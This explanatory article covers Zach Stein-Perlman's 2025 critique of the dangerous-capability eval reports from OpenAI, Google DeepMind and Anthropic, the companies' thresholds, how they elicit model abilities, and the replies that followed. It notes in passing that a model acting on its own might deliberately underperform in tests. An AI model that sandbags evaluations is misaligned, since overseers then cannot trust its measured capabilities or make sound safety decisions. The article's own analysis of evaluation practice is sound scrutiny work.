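# Zach Stein-Perlman's 2025 critique of AI companies' dangerous-capability reports, and what followed

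## How AI companies argued in early 2025 that their models were safe

A dangerous-capability evaluation, or eval, tests whether an AI model could do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out a serious cyberattack. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic run evals on their most capable models. They publish the results and their conclusions in a document called a model card or system card, and that part of the document is the eval report. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the watchdog website AI Lab Watch by himself, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the published results mostly did not support the companies' conclusion that their models lacked dangerous capabilities.

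System cards cover more than dangerous-capability evals. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the eval report takes up roughly the last 35 of some 120 pages, after chapters on refusals, bias and the models' tendency to deceive. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of recent reports, gives two reasons for publishing eval results. They provide the public with evidence for a company's safety claims, and they let third parties scrutinise how the company tested.

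### Thresholds and safeguards

Companies have tied decisions to these results through safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, and twelve had one when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must put stronger safeguards in place. OpenAI, for instance, commits not to release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A company can release a model below the threshold with ordinary protections, so it has an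 interest in finding that its model is below.

In spring 2025, the companies' thresholds for biological weapons were very similar. Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain or deploy such a weapon, compared with the online resources available in 2023. OpenAI asked much the same about novices, with the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind asked about actors with few resources. All three questions concern uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025), which the industry's association published on 12 May, compares these wordings and reports that the companies had not agreed on what "significant" meant, how much evidence would show that a model had crossed the line, or how to translate test performance into risk. Stein-Perlman's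 complaint four weeks later centred on the last of these gaps.

### The rule-out argument

Anthropic divides its evals into two categories. A rule-in eval is meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold; it sets a high bar and typically involves a trial with human participants. A rule-out eval is meant to show that a model is still below the threshold, and Anthropic placed most of its tests in this category. If the model misses a performance target on a rule-out eval, Anthropic concludes that the model does not yet have the capability of concern.

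No company laid out the logic premise by premise. The following is a reconstruction, with T standing for some level on the test:

1. A model with the dangerous capability would score at least T on this test, if testers drew out its full ability.
2. This model scored below T.
3. The test drew out this model's full ability.

It follows that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The argument is valid, so any dispute has to be about the premises.

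In an invented example, a company writes 100 questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments, decides that any model able to help a novice build a weapon would get at least 60 right, and finds that its new model gets 45. The threshold could be wrong. If a novice needs help with only a few steps, a model scoring 40 could already give it, so a score of 45 would not show that the model is safe. If the model had instead scored 72, that would not prove it dangerous, since it might know the textbook and still be useless to someone working in a lab, but the company would need some other reason for calling it safe. The score of 45 could also understate what the model can do. If 20 of the 55 wrong answers came from the model giving up early or putting a correct answer in the wrong format, a real user would ask again. The model's true score would then be 65, and the company would have ruled out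 a capability that the test, done properly, could not rule out.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. It includes giving the model tools, improving the prompts, fixing trivial failures of the kind just described, and choosing how many attempts to count. Under the scoring rule pass@k, a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves each task on one try in ten scores 10% under pass@1 and, if the tries are independent, 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, under pass@10. A company can rule out a capability without perfect elicitation. If it can show that better methods would add at most 10 points, a score more than 10 points below T is enough. But the company has to justify that margin, and its size is seldom obvious.

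The first and third premises correspond to assumptions that *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identified in company safety plans. The paper pointed out that a test can rule out a dangerous task only if success on the test is necessary for success on the task. If a model could cause the harm another way, failing the test is only weak evidence of safety. The paper also identified an assumption about the tests as a whole, that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.

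For misuse by people, they thought companies might be able to justify the assumptions, particularly if testers get a version of the model that has no safety training and that they can retrain, while the public gets only monitored access. For a model acting on its own, they saw no way to do so at present, since it might find routes that humans had missed or deliberately underperform in tests. They wanted regulators to make companies publish and defend their assumptions, have outside experts review the defence, and halt development if it fell short.

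### The reports of spring 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) contrasted this with Google's July 2023 pledge at the White House to publish reports, including dangerous-capability evals, for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A spokesperson told the reporters on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming".

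Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after releasing the model. The card described a further report on dangerous-capability evals as "coming soon". Kahn and Nolan's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* (2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google later reported that the model had reached none of the company's thresholds. British lawmakers were still unhappy about the delay in August, when they wrote a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Fortune covered in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

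OpenAI and Meta drew similar criticism to Google. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after launch, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short on detail, as Nolan and Kahn noted. These complaints were about whether and when a report appeared. A company could answer them by publishing on time, without helping readers judge whether the numbers supported the conclusion.

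Anthropic's May 2025 report was timely and substantial, and for one of the two models it covered, Claude Opus 4, the company declined to make the usual argument that dangerous capabilities could be ruled out. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which involves training the model to refuse dangerous weapons requests and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the model) against opportunistic theft. It released Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that it had not determined that Opus 4 needed the stricter standard, but that its policy requires it to strengthen protections unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

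The new measures included classifiers that monitor prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material, a bounty for people who find ways around the classifiers, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits the rate of outbound data to make it hard to steal the model's weights, which are large, before anyone notices.

Claude Sonnet 4, the less capable of the pair, stayed under ASL-2 because Anthropic judged it below the threshold. Anthropic drew on the same tests for both decisions. In the uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus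 or minus 11 to 13 points. In two further tests, the models worked through long virology tasks by themselves.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-offs | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable risk up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 (best of five attempts) | Rule-out below 50%; rule-in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 (pass@5) | Rule-out below 50%; rule-in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |

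Neither decision follows automatically from the cut-offs. Opus 4 was on the acceptable side of the cut-off in the uplift trial, but Anthropic still considered the result too close to call. Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out line on both virology tasks, in a middle range where Anthropic's own scheme called for more evaluation. It also passed Anthropic's threshold on a separate virology quiz by beating the average human expert.

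The remaining case for Sonnet 4 was a judgement based on several kinds of evidence. Deloitte's experts, who probed the models in long conversations, found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor and clearly weaker than Opus 4. The uplift trial supported the same conclusion, although Anthropic had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. The Frontier Model Forum recommended weighing several sources together, and Anthropic's judgement may well have been right. But readers could not reconstruct it from the published numbers, and Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish, though it shared its complete assessment with outside testing partners.

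For Opus 4, Anthropic still ruled out the abilities that would call for ASL-4, such as substantial help to state weapons programmes, but it now relied on its safeguards to argue that the model was safe from misuse by less expert people. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman remarked that a company had now said its safeguards were what he calls "load-bearing", meaning that its safety claim depended on them.

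### Critics before June 2025

The most direct forerunner of Stein-Perlman's post was Luca Righetti's *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, which examined a single model, o1-preview. OpenAI released the model in September 2024 and rated it "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, which meant that it could help experts but not novices. A "high" rating would have required extra safeguards before release. For each of the three multiple-choice tests that OpenAI cited, Righetti, writing in a personal capacity, asked whether the test was clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and whether the model clearly failed it. A test would support OpenAI's conclusion only if both answers were yes.

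The final model scored 81% on ProtocolQA, a test of spotting errors in laboratory protocols. Human experts with access to Google had scored about 79%, a comparison that OpenAI left out, so the second premise was clearly false for this test. On a test of unwritten laboratory know-how, a near-final version scored 69%. OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the model had failed.

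The third test, on planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA, did show a gap, with the model scoring 39% and experts 60%. Here Righetti doubted the other premises. The test was designed around professional research, so a model might fail it and still be useful to a novice. The experts had also used specialised DNA software that o1-preview lacked. But when the US AI Safety Institute gave models such software, it found no clear effect on that test.

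Righetti also questioned using a model's solo score to measure uplift. On an earlier set of long biology questions, novices' scores rose from 20–30% to 50–70% when they worked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while GPT-4o by itself may have scored close to zero (OpenAI did not make clear whether the questions were the same). In a comment under his post, the creator of BioLP-bench, another protocol test, reported that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored within five points of each other on ProtocolQA, yet GPT-4o did more than twice as well on BioLP-bench, which was meant to measure something similar. Righetti could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and was unsure whether OpenAI could either. He credited the company with publishing enough to let him check, which others had not.

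Stein-Perlman had earlier examined AI companies' safety practices more broadly. On 30 April 2024 he launched AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of what the companies should do and what they were doing. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He had first hoped to attract public attention but no longer expected to by launch, and he said he was publishing largely to find out whether to continue the project.

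A month later, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) examined outside testing, which is one way to check whether a company has drawn out a model's full ability. It found just one recent case of a company giving an independent evaluator access to a model before release. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini models with the UK's AI Safety Institute, but it left the safety training in and did not let the institute retrain them. Stein-Perlman also warned against confusing this kind of testing with red-teaming, in which invited experts spend perhaps ten hours each trying to get dangerous output from a model, whereas an evaluator brings tests that may have taken 10,000 hours to build. One reader replied that an employee at one of the companies had defended making little use of outside evaluators, telling him that they were slow and that the company was far better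 at eliciting its own models' abilities.

Later in 2024 Stein-Perlman collected recommendations for the companies' own testing, including reading transcripts to find failures that a user could easily fix. He admitted that he had not worked out which evals were good, and that this might matter more than everything on his list. By late May 2025 he was building a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, to go through the companies' evals one at a time. He wrote in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* that, as far as he knew, it was "approximately the only analysis" of its kind. The June post drew on the same reading of the evals.

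## The June 2025 post and its evidence, company by company

Stein-Perlman published the post on 9 June 2025. His main charge was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results, many of which looked strong, indicated safety, especially for biological weapons and cyberattacks. He also said that the companies elicited their models poorly, so the scores understated the models' abilities by an amount outsiders could not determine. He therefore disputed both the threshold and the elicitation in the rule-out argument. He did not claim that the companies had released dangerous models. He came closest when he wrote that the biology results for OpenAI's o3 "seem to suggest" dangerous abilities and certainly did not seem to rule them out.

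Of the companies he covered, those three published results. Stein-Perlman noted that Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber risks but released no scores, and that Amazon reported some light red-teaming of its Nova models, also without scores. His late-May post announcing his website also covered xAI, which at that point ran no dangerous-capability evals but said it planned to. Four days after the June post, the research group Epoch AI published Ho and Berg's (2025) *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which also found no published biology results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

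### Biological weapons

In its *o3 and o4 mini system card*, OpenAI rated both models below its "High" threshold but described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The card reported four tests. Stein-Perlman wrote that o3 did well on the first and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three, but the published results are more mixed.

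| Test | Human baseline | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on the five stages of making a biological threat | None given | Above 20% at every stage (version without safety training); OpenAI calls the test nearly saturated |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments, multiple choice | Average 40% | Above the baseline |
| Troubleshooting lab protocols, written answers | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | One version above 42%, none above 54% |
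| Unwritten laboratory know-how, multiple choice | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Above 63%, below 80% |

Nineteen PhD scientists took the protocol test. The only version of o3 to beat their median score could browse the web and had no safety training, and the version OpenAI released scored below the median. The virology result is also weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because the much older GPT-4o beat the same baseline.

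His complaint about the missing reasoning still holds after these corrections. A company needs some idea of where a threshold is to call a model "on the cusp" of it, but OpenAI didn't say what score on any of the four tests would have put o3 over the threshold. It also didn't explain how a comparison with PhD scientists bears on what a novice could do with the model's help.

Google DeepMind published less. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave scores on six sets of multiple-choice questions, without human scores for comparison. The company said it assumed that a model unable to answer such questions is less likely to enable severe harm, because the knowledge they test is necessary but not sufficient for a malicious actor. Under that assumption, only low scores are reassuring, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on all six sets.

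The conclusion therefore rested on a second exercise, in which experts judged the model's answers to open-ended questions. Google described the outcome only in words, saying that the model potentially lowered barriers at several stages but did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottlenecks. Stein-Perlman objected that this left unclear whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or safe even if it was stronger. The wording also leaves open whether the model met DeepMind's threshold, because a model could "significantly assist" an actor with few resources without helping consistently or completely.

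Anthropic gave the most detail. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no clear risk thresholds for individual biology tests, so outsiders could check only Anthropic's. Stein-Perlman called two of Anthropic's thresholds absurd and gave his reasons on his website, not in the post.

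One was the 5× cut-off for significant added risk in the uplift trial. The control group had averaged 25%, and Ho and Berg asked whether a group would really need to score 125% to reach the cut-off. Anthropic did not specify the range of marks, but if they stop at 100%, even perfect plans from every participant would give an uplift of only 4×.

Anthropic also stated the threshold as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define the term. If it means the difference between the two groups' scores, the Claude group would need to score 105%. Ho and Berg guessed that it means (m − c)/m, where m is the score of the group with the model and c is the control group's score. Under that definition, m = 5c gives 4c/5c = 0.8, so the two forms of the threshold agree, and both require a score of 125%.

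The system card for the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shows where the 5× came from. Anthropic had estimated the uplift that would matter in a "real-world" trial. To be conservative, it then used a similar figure for written plans, which it considered a much weaker proxy. A 5× threshold makes sense when success is rare, such as a rise from 1% of attempts succeeding to 5%, but not when the control group already scores 25%. In the same card, Anthropic had pre-registered a more usable standard, under which an average score of 80% in the group with the model would indicate dangerous capability. With a control score of 25%, that is an uplift of 3.2×. The 0.8 in the later card may be left over from the 80% standard. When Anthropic revised the Claude 4 card in July and September 2025, it listed no change to the uplift thresholds.

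The unreachable threshold probably had little effect on the decisions, because ruling out the capability depended on the lower figure of 2.8×, or 70% with this control group, which a model could reach. The small groups are a bigger weakness, because a ratio based on 8 to 10 people per group is unstable. The control score had a margin of 13 points either way. If the control group had averaged 15%, Sonnet 4's 42% would have been exactly 2.8×. The ratio also depends on grading. Anthropic originally reported an uplift of about 2.1× for Sonnet 3.7, but it was 1.53× under Deloitte's updated marking scheme.

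The other threshold he called absurd was for 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic would have been concerned if a model matched or beat experts on more than 80% of them, which it took to mean 27. Both Claude 4 models beat the experts on 17. A model exactly as good as the experts should beat them on about half the questions, so the Claude 4 models look roughly as good as the experts. A model would have to be well above expert level to reach 27, although the stated worry was a model that helps people with a basic scientific background.

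Stein-Perlman also noted that Anthropic reused a test it had retired. In the Sonnet 3.7 card, the company had called LAB-Bench, a set of public biology questions, saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. It used the questions again for Claude 4, with a threshold of human-level performance on all four parts, and did not mention its earlier judgment. Opus 4 reached human level on three parts and fell well short on the fourth, which involves reading figures. Anthropic also repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that this does not show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities.

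### Cyberattacks

Much of the cyber evidence comes from capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant breaks into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI said it rated o3 and o4-mini below "High" because they did not "sufficiently succeed" on professional-level challenges and could not complete realistic simulated attacks without being given solver code. Against the first reason, Stein-Perlman cited Deep Research's score of 70% on the professional challenges without internet access. Deep Research is a web-research agent that OpenAI built on an early version of o3, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). The released o3 solved 59% of the professional challenges when OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at each. OpenAI did not say what score would have been sufficient.

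Stein-Perlman quoted the second reason but did not dispute it, and it is the better one. OpenAI built a simulated network resembling a small online retailer's. No model broke through it unaided, or even when given a rough plan of attack. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, also tested o3, which solved none of its four hard challenges. The firm concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI's conclusion on cyber risk was better supported than Stein-Perlman's short paragraph suggests, though readers still could not tell what result would have reversed it.

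DeepMind fared best of the companies. On a new benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, which DeepMind set at the level of an experienced security professional. The model's overall performance triggered an internal alert that DeepMind deliberately sets well below the actual capability threshold. Google said that a revised model might reach the threshold within a few months, and that the company was speeding up its work on safeguards.

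In late May, Stein-Perlman wrote that DeepMind had not shown the model to be safe, because better tools might well have raised its scores. By 9 June, he accepted that the reported results were low enough to suggest the model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities. He still objected that DeepMind had not published its thresholds or said exactly what would change its mind.

Anthropic named two kinds of test as its key indicators of catastrophic cyber risk. The first was a set of four challenges, each spread over several networked machines. Opus 4 solved two of them, and Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. The second test used three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each. Anthropic gave no scores for Opus 4 on this test and reported only that it generally did better than Sonnet 3.7. Stein-Perlman observed that Opus 4 must have done very well, since Sonnet 3.7 had fully succeeded on two of the three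 networks. Anthropic did not run this test on Sonnet 4, although it released that model under weaker safeguards than Opus 4.

Anthropic had given a possible answer for Sonnet 3.7 but did not repeat it. The model used specialised attack software that handled the low-level steps and did not yet work outside these scenarios, so Anthropic did not treat success as a sign of immediate harm. That is a fair reason not to be alarmed by a high score, but it also makes the test a poor key indicator, because neither a high nor a low score would then show much.

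Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities. The closest thing to one appeared in the discussion of exploiting insecure software on remote servers. For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said that meaningful help with real operations required, at a minimum, consistent success, "particularly near 100%" on easy and medium challenges. Opus 4 solved five of the seven challenges at those levels and neither of the two hard ones. By that standard, Anthropic's rule-out holds up, but the company left the near-100% figure out of the Claude 4 card. Stein-Perlman put this part of Anthropic's reasoning in a footnote.

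### Elicitation

He called his examples of weak elicitation "cherry-picked" because the companies published too little for a systematic analysis. In the most dramatic example, Meta's models scored poorly on the CyberSecEval 2 cyber tests, and Meta concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. When other researchers reran the tests and let the model reason step by step and use tools, the score on one group of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepted that the model had no dangerous cyber capabilities, so Meta's conclusion was true. But the low scores didn't support it, because a much more capable model would also have scored poorly when tested the same way.

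His example from Anthropic concerns RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, which measures how well a model can do AI research and development. On four of the tasks, a model scores 0 for the solution it starts with and 1 for matching an expert's. Anthropic measured 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. According to Stein-Perlman, it measured 0.21 for the preceding model, known informally as Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier measured 0.51 for that model. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for the older model was about ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

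Anthropic had warned that infrastructure differences made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed the real cause was worse elicitation, but he acknowledged there might be "a fine reason" and asked Anthropic to explain. In May he had admitted that METR's way of reporting results was complicated and that he had not looked into it.

His DeepMind example supports that caution. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, then recalculated the figure using METR's method, which gives credit for multiple attempts. Stein-Perlman gives the new figure as about 0.72, and Google's revised card has 0.73. The new scoring rule moved the result by almost 0.6 with no change to the model, so a scoring difference could easily account for the gap of 0.3 between Anthropic and METR. The revised card lists the 0.73 in its summary table, and a few pages later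 DeepMind still rules out the ability to accelerate AI research, citing the model's "poor median performance".

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is how ten attempts turned 10% into about 65% in the earlier example. The formula applies to each task separately. A model that averages 10% because it always solves the same tenth of the tasks will still score 10% with ten attempts. An average of 10% on single attempts is therefore compatible with anything from 10% to about 65% on ten.

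The formula requires a probability of passing, so it does not fit RE-Bench, which grades each run. The benefit of extra attempts then depends on how much the grades vary, and calculating a best-of-ten score requires the individual runs as well as their mean. Suppose two models both average 0.15. One scores 0.15 every time, so its best of ten is also 0.15. The other has a 10% chance of scoring 1.5 on each run and otherwise scores zero. It has a 65% chance of at least one good run in ten, and its best of ten averages about 0.98.

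Extra attempts should count only if the user can tell which one succeeded. On a set of creative biology questions, Sonnet 4 averaged 0.37 but reached 0.74 when graders took the best of 30 answers. Anthropic considered the average more faithful because a would-be attacker could not tell which of the 30 was right. In AI research, the user usually can tell, since an engineer can run ten versions of a program and keep the fastest. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. Stein-Perlman agreed, and objected that Anthropic and OpenAI now gave models a single attempt on AI research tasks.

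This is too sweeping as a description of the Claude 4 card. Anthropic did average over single attempts on its software-engineering test, but it reported the best run on several research tasks. Some of those results still support his argument. In one task, the models had to speed up the training of a small language model, and the threshold was an expert's fourfold speedup. Both Claude 4 models exceeded that threshold in their best runs, but Anthropic judged them on their averages, about 3.0× for Opus 4 and 1.9× for Sonnet 4, and recorded both as below it.

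The same card contains another sign of weak elicitation that he did not use. On a second set of research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355, below its less capable predecessor's 0.440. Anthropic suggested this might be partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model. All the scores were well under the rule-out threshold of 0.6, so the flaw may not have affected the decision.

Stein-Perlman concluded from his examples that models' reported capabilities were "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker than their true capabilities" overall. His hand-picked examples show that the error can be large enough to reverse a result, but they cannot establish the overall claim, and he had said himself that systematic analysis was impossible. OpenAI conceded part of the point in its own card, calling its results a lower bound and saying that better elicitation could substantially raise the cyber scores.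 It did not estimate by how much, and ruling out a dangerous capability requires that estimate.

### What he asked for

Stein-Perlman closed with five requests. He wanted companies to report their results, explain how they interpreted them, and say what would change their minds. He thought these three "should be easy". He also wanted better elicitation and "some hard accountability", and acknowledged that both would take more resources. By accountability he meant a mechanism for showing that a company had run its evals well and interpreted them properly. No such mechanism existed. In a footnote he acknowledged that some of the practices he found dubious might be justified, or at least better than the published summaries suggested.

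## Replies, and the companies' turn to safeguards in summer 2025

None of the companies is known to have replied publicly to Stein-Perlman's June post. It drew a short discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, but nobody there identified themselves as company staff. Stein-Perlman had reported the only known disagreement from inside a company slightly earlier, in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. He wrote that "a reasonable Anthropic human" disagreed with him about giving models a single attempt at software-engineering problems. He said he couldn't yet state that person's view properly, so the reasoning is unknown.

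OpenAI gave a reason for the same practice in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) in July, though not in reply to Stein-Perlman. It explained that a real engineer has to write a fix without seeing the hidden tests that will grade it. This is a fair point, since the engineer could not tell which of several attempts had worked, but it does not answer his other argument, that a developer can probably turn an occasional success into a reliable one.

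xAI had the most direct invitation to respond. Stein-Perlman published a long attack on its safety framework later in the summer, and when he reposted it a week afterwards he noted that xAI had not replied.

### Replies from outside the companies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose note Stein-Perlman linked under the post, thought it plausible that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 were above their companies' thresholds for biological weapons. He put the probability at perhaps 35% for a well-elicited o3, so he thought OpenAI's conclusion was more likely right than wrong. He objected that no public test ruled the danger out, while all three models outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Anthropic's uplift trial came closest to ruling it out, but it gave no evidence about o3 or Gemini. He thought Anthropic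 had done the best job of the companies, but that the public evidence was also consistent with Anthropic having picked thresholds to get the answer it wanted.

Greenblatt wanted companies to state their uncertainty, ideally as a number, and to bring in expert auditors with no conflict of interest, who would examine the confidential details and publish their own verdict. He also thought that a company that considered a release worth the expected deaths should say so and explain why. One reader answered that no legal department would approve such a statement. Another worried that announcing that a model could help with weapons would encourage people to try it, and suggested that companies report to a third party, which would decide what to make public. If anything, this worry supports the use of auditors.

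The main defence of the companies' secrecy is the same worry about information hazards, meaning details that could help an attacker. In its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind gave this as the reason for withholding its threat models. Ho and Berg accepted part of the defence, but pointed out that companies also left out details that seem unlikely to help an attacker, such as the range of possible marks in Anthropic's uplift trial, the elicitation methods, and who did the red-teaming. Most of what Stein-Perlman asked for also seems unlikely to help an attacker. For example, a company can say what score would change its mind without publishing any test questions. Ho and Berg added that companies have an incentive to under-test, because finding danger brings extra work, and that readers might reasonably trust outside testers more.

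Ho and Berg were less sure than Stein-Perlman that high scores were alarming. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evals, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already overtaken human experts on most of the public sets, but Ho and Berg considered these high scores ambiguous. ProtocolQA, for instance, plants errors in published protocols, and a real attacker could look up the correct version. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative because it targets practical know-how that is hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but no good reason to rule it out either, so they thought Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4 were largely justified.

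A commenter called Noosphere89 defended the high thresholds that Stein-Perlman had called absurd. The commenter argued that current tests don't require a model to remember things over a long project or to learn as it goes, so a model can do very well on them and still be of little practical use. This defence is coherent, because if the real task is much harder than the test, any model that can do the real task will get nearly everything on the test right, and the threshold should be high. But it fits a model working alone better than a model advising a person, because the person can supply the memory and continuity. It also doesn't justify a threshold that no possible score would reach. Noosphere89 was also puzzled that Anthropic had cleared Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4, since on this view either both models should have been dangerous or neither.

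Another commenter, sanxiyn, thought the companies' cyber scores were far too low. The commenter said that Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that disclosure was under way. The comment gave no details to check, and finding a vulnerability is only one part of a serious attack.

Some readers thought the whole exercise was misguided. One commented on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Stein-Perlman's post that companies report what benefits them, and that the eval reports were "virtue signaling" for the public and shareholders. In a separate exchange, a critic called many safety frameworks and eval results propaganda, and therefore worse than publishing nothing. The critic preferred to judge a company by the regulation it lobbied for. Stein-Perlman answered that he was not worried about current models, but cared about the reports because sloppy or misleading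 ones suggested that a company would miss later warning signs or would not be honest about them. The two also disagreed about whether anything a company might plausibly do would make much difference once AI systems are far smarter than people. If nothing would, small differences in preparedness hardly matter.

Stein-Perlman himself was unsure whether the subject mattered. In the first comment under his post, he asked "So what?" and answered that he didn't know. He did not expect eval results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or releases, and didn't really see governments using them. Within two months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both cited evals when switching on stronger safeguards, which counts somewhat against his expectation, though OpenAI's scores had barely moved.

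### Were the companies wrong?

A company can fail to support a true claim. Greenblatt, who gave the 35% figure, thought both that the companies had not justified their conclusions and that those conclusions might be true. The evidence that the conclusions were false is much weaker than the evidence that the companies had not justified them.

The main reason to doubt the danger is that written tests leave out the physical work. Ho and Berg discussed two versions of this objection. The first is that making a pathogen takes manual skill, which people acquire by practice. The second is that it takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. They thought the first somewhat overstated, since virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles. As for the second, many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

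A trial of novices doing real laboratory work, with and without a model, would be better evidence than any question set. Ho and Berg reported in June that companies were starting to move towards such studies, and Anthropic had funded longer-term research on laboratory skills. They warned that these trials could also mislead. A trial that supplies the equipment or sets too simple a task would exaggerate the danger. One that lasts a few weeks with mildly interested volunteers could understate what a determined person would achieve over a much longer period.

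Experts leaned towards taking the risk seriously. OpenAI had seven biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT Agent that had no safety training. OpenAI reported that the experts found the model about as good as a specialist at answering questions, and saw substantial benefits for people who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. The model also made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person.

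The most pointed evidence comes from a passage that xAI deleted from its report on Grok 4. The passage described tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to the passage, the institute found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert create a chemical or biological weapon, and that other deployed frontier models were similar. Stein-Perlman preserved the text in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) and found that xAI had removed it within about two days without announcing the change. If xAI summarised the finding accurately, an outside tester with no product to sell shared his suspicion about that generation of models. But finding a plausible risk falls well short of showing that any model had crossed a company's threshold.

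### From "cannot" to "is prevented"

On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Results on the four biology tests that OpenAI had also reported for o3 gave little reason to treat the new model differently. OpenAI reported no clear gain over o3 on three of them. On the fourth, troubleshooting lab protocols, the new model had the highest score but still fell below the median expert. o3 also fell below the median expert. Its one result above that level dropped after OpenAI did more to exclude answers that a model could find online.

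The outside firm SecureBio found a clearer difference. On ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio thought this ability to find and combine sources would be particularly useful to a malicious user. OpenAI explained that each recent improvement might look minor, but that together they could bring a model past the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle a gradual trend, but it means OpenAI did not identify a result that separated the new model from o3, which it had cleared in April.

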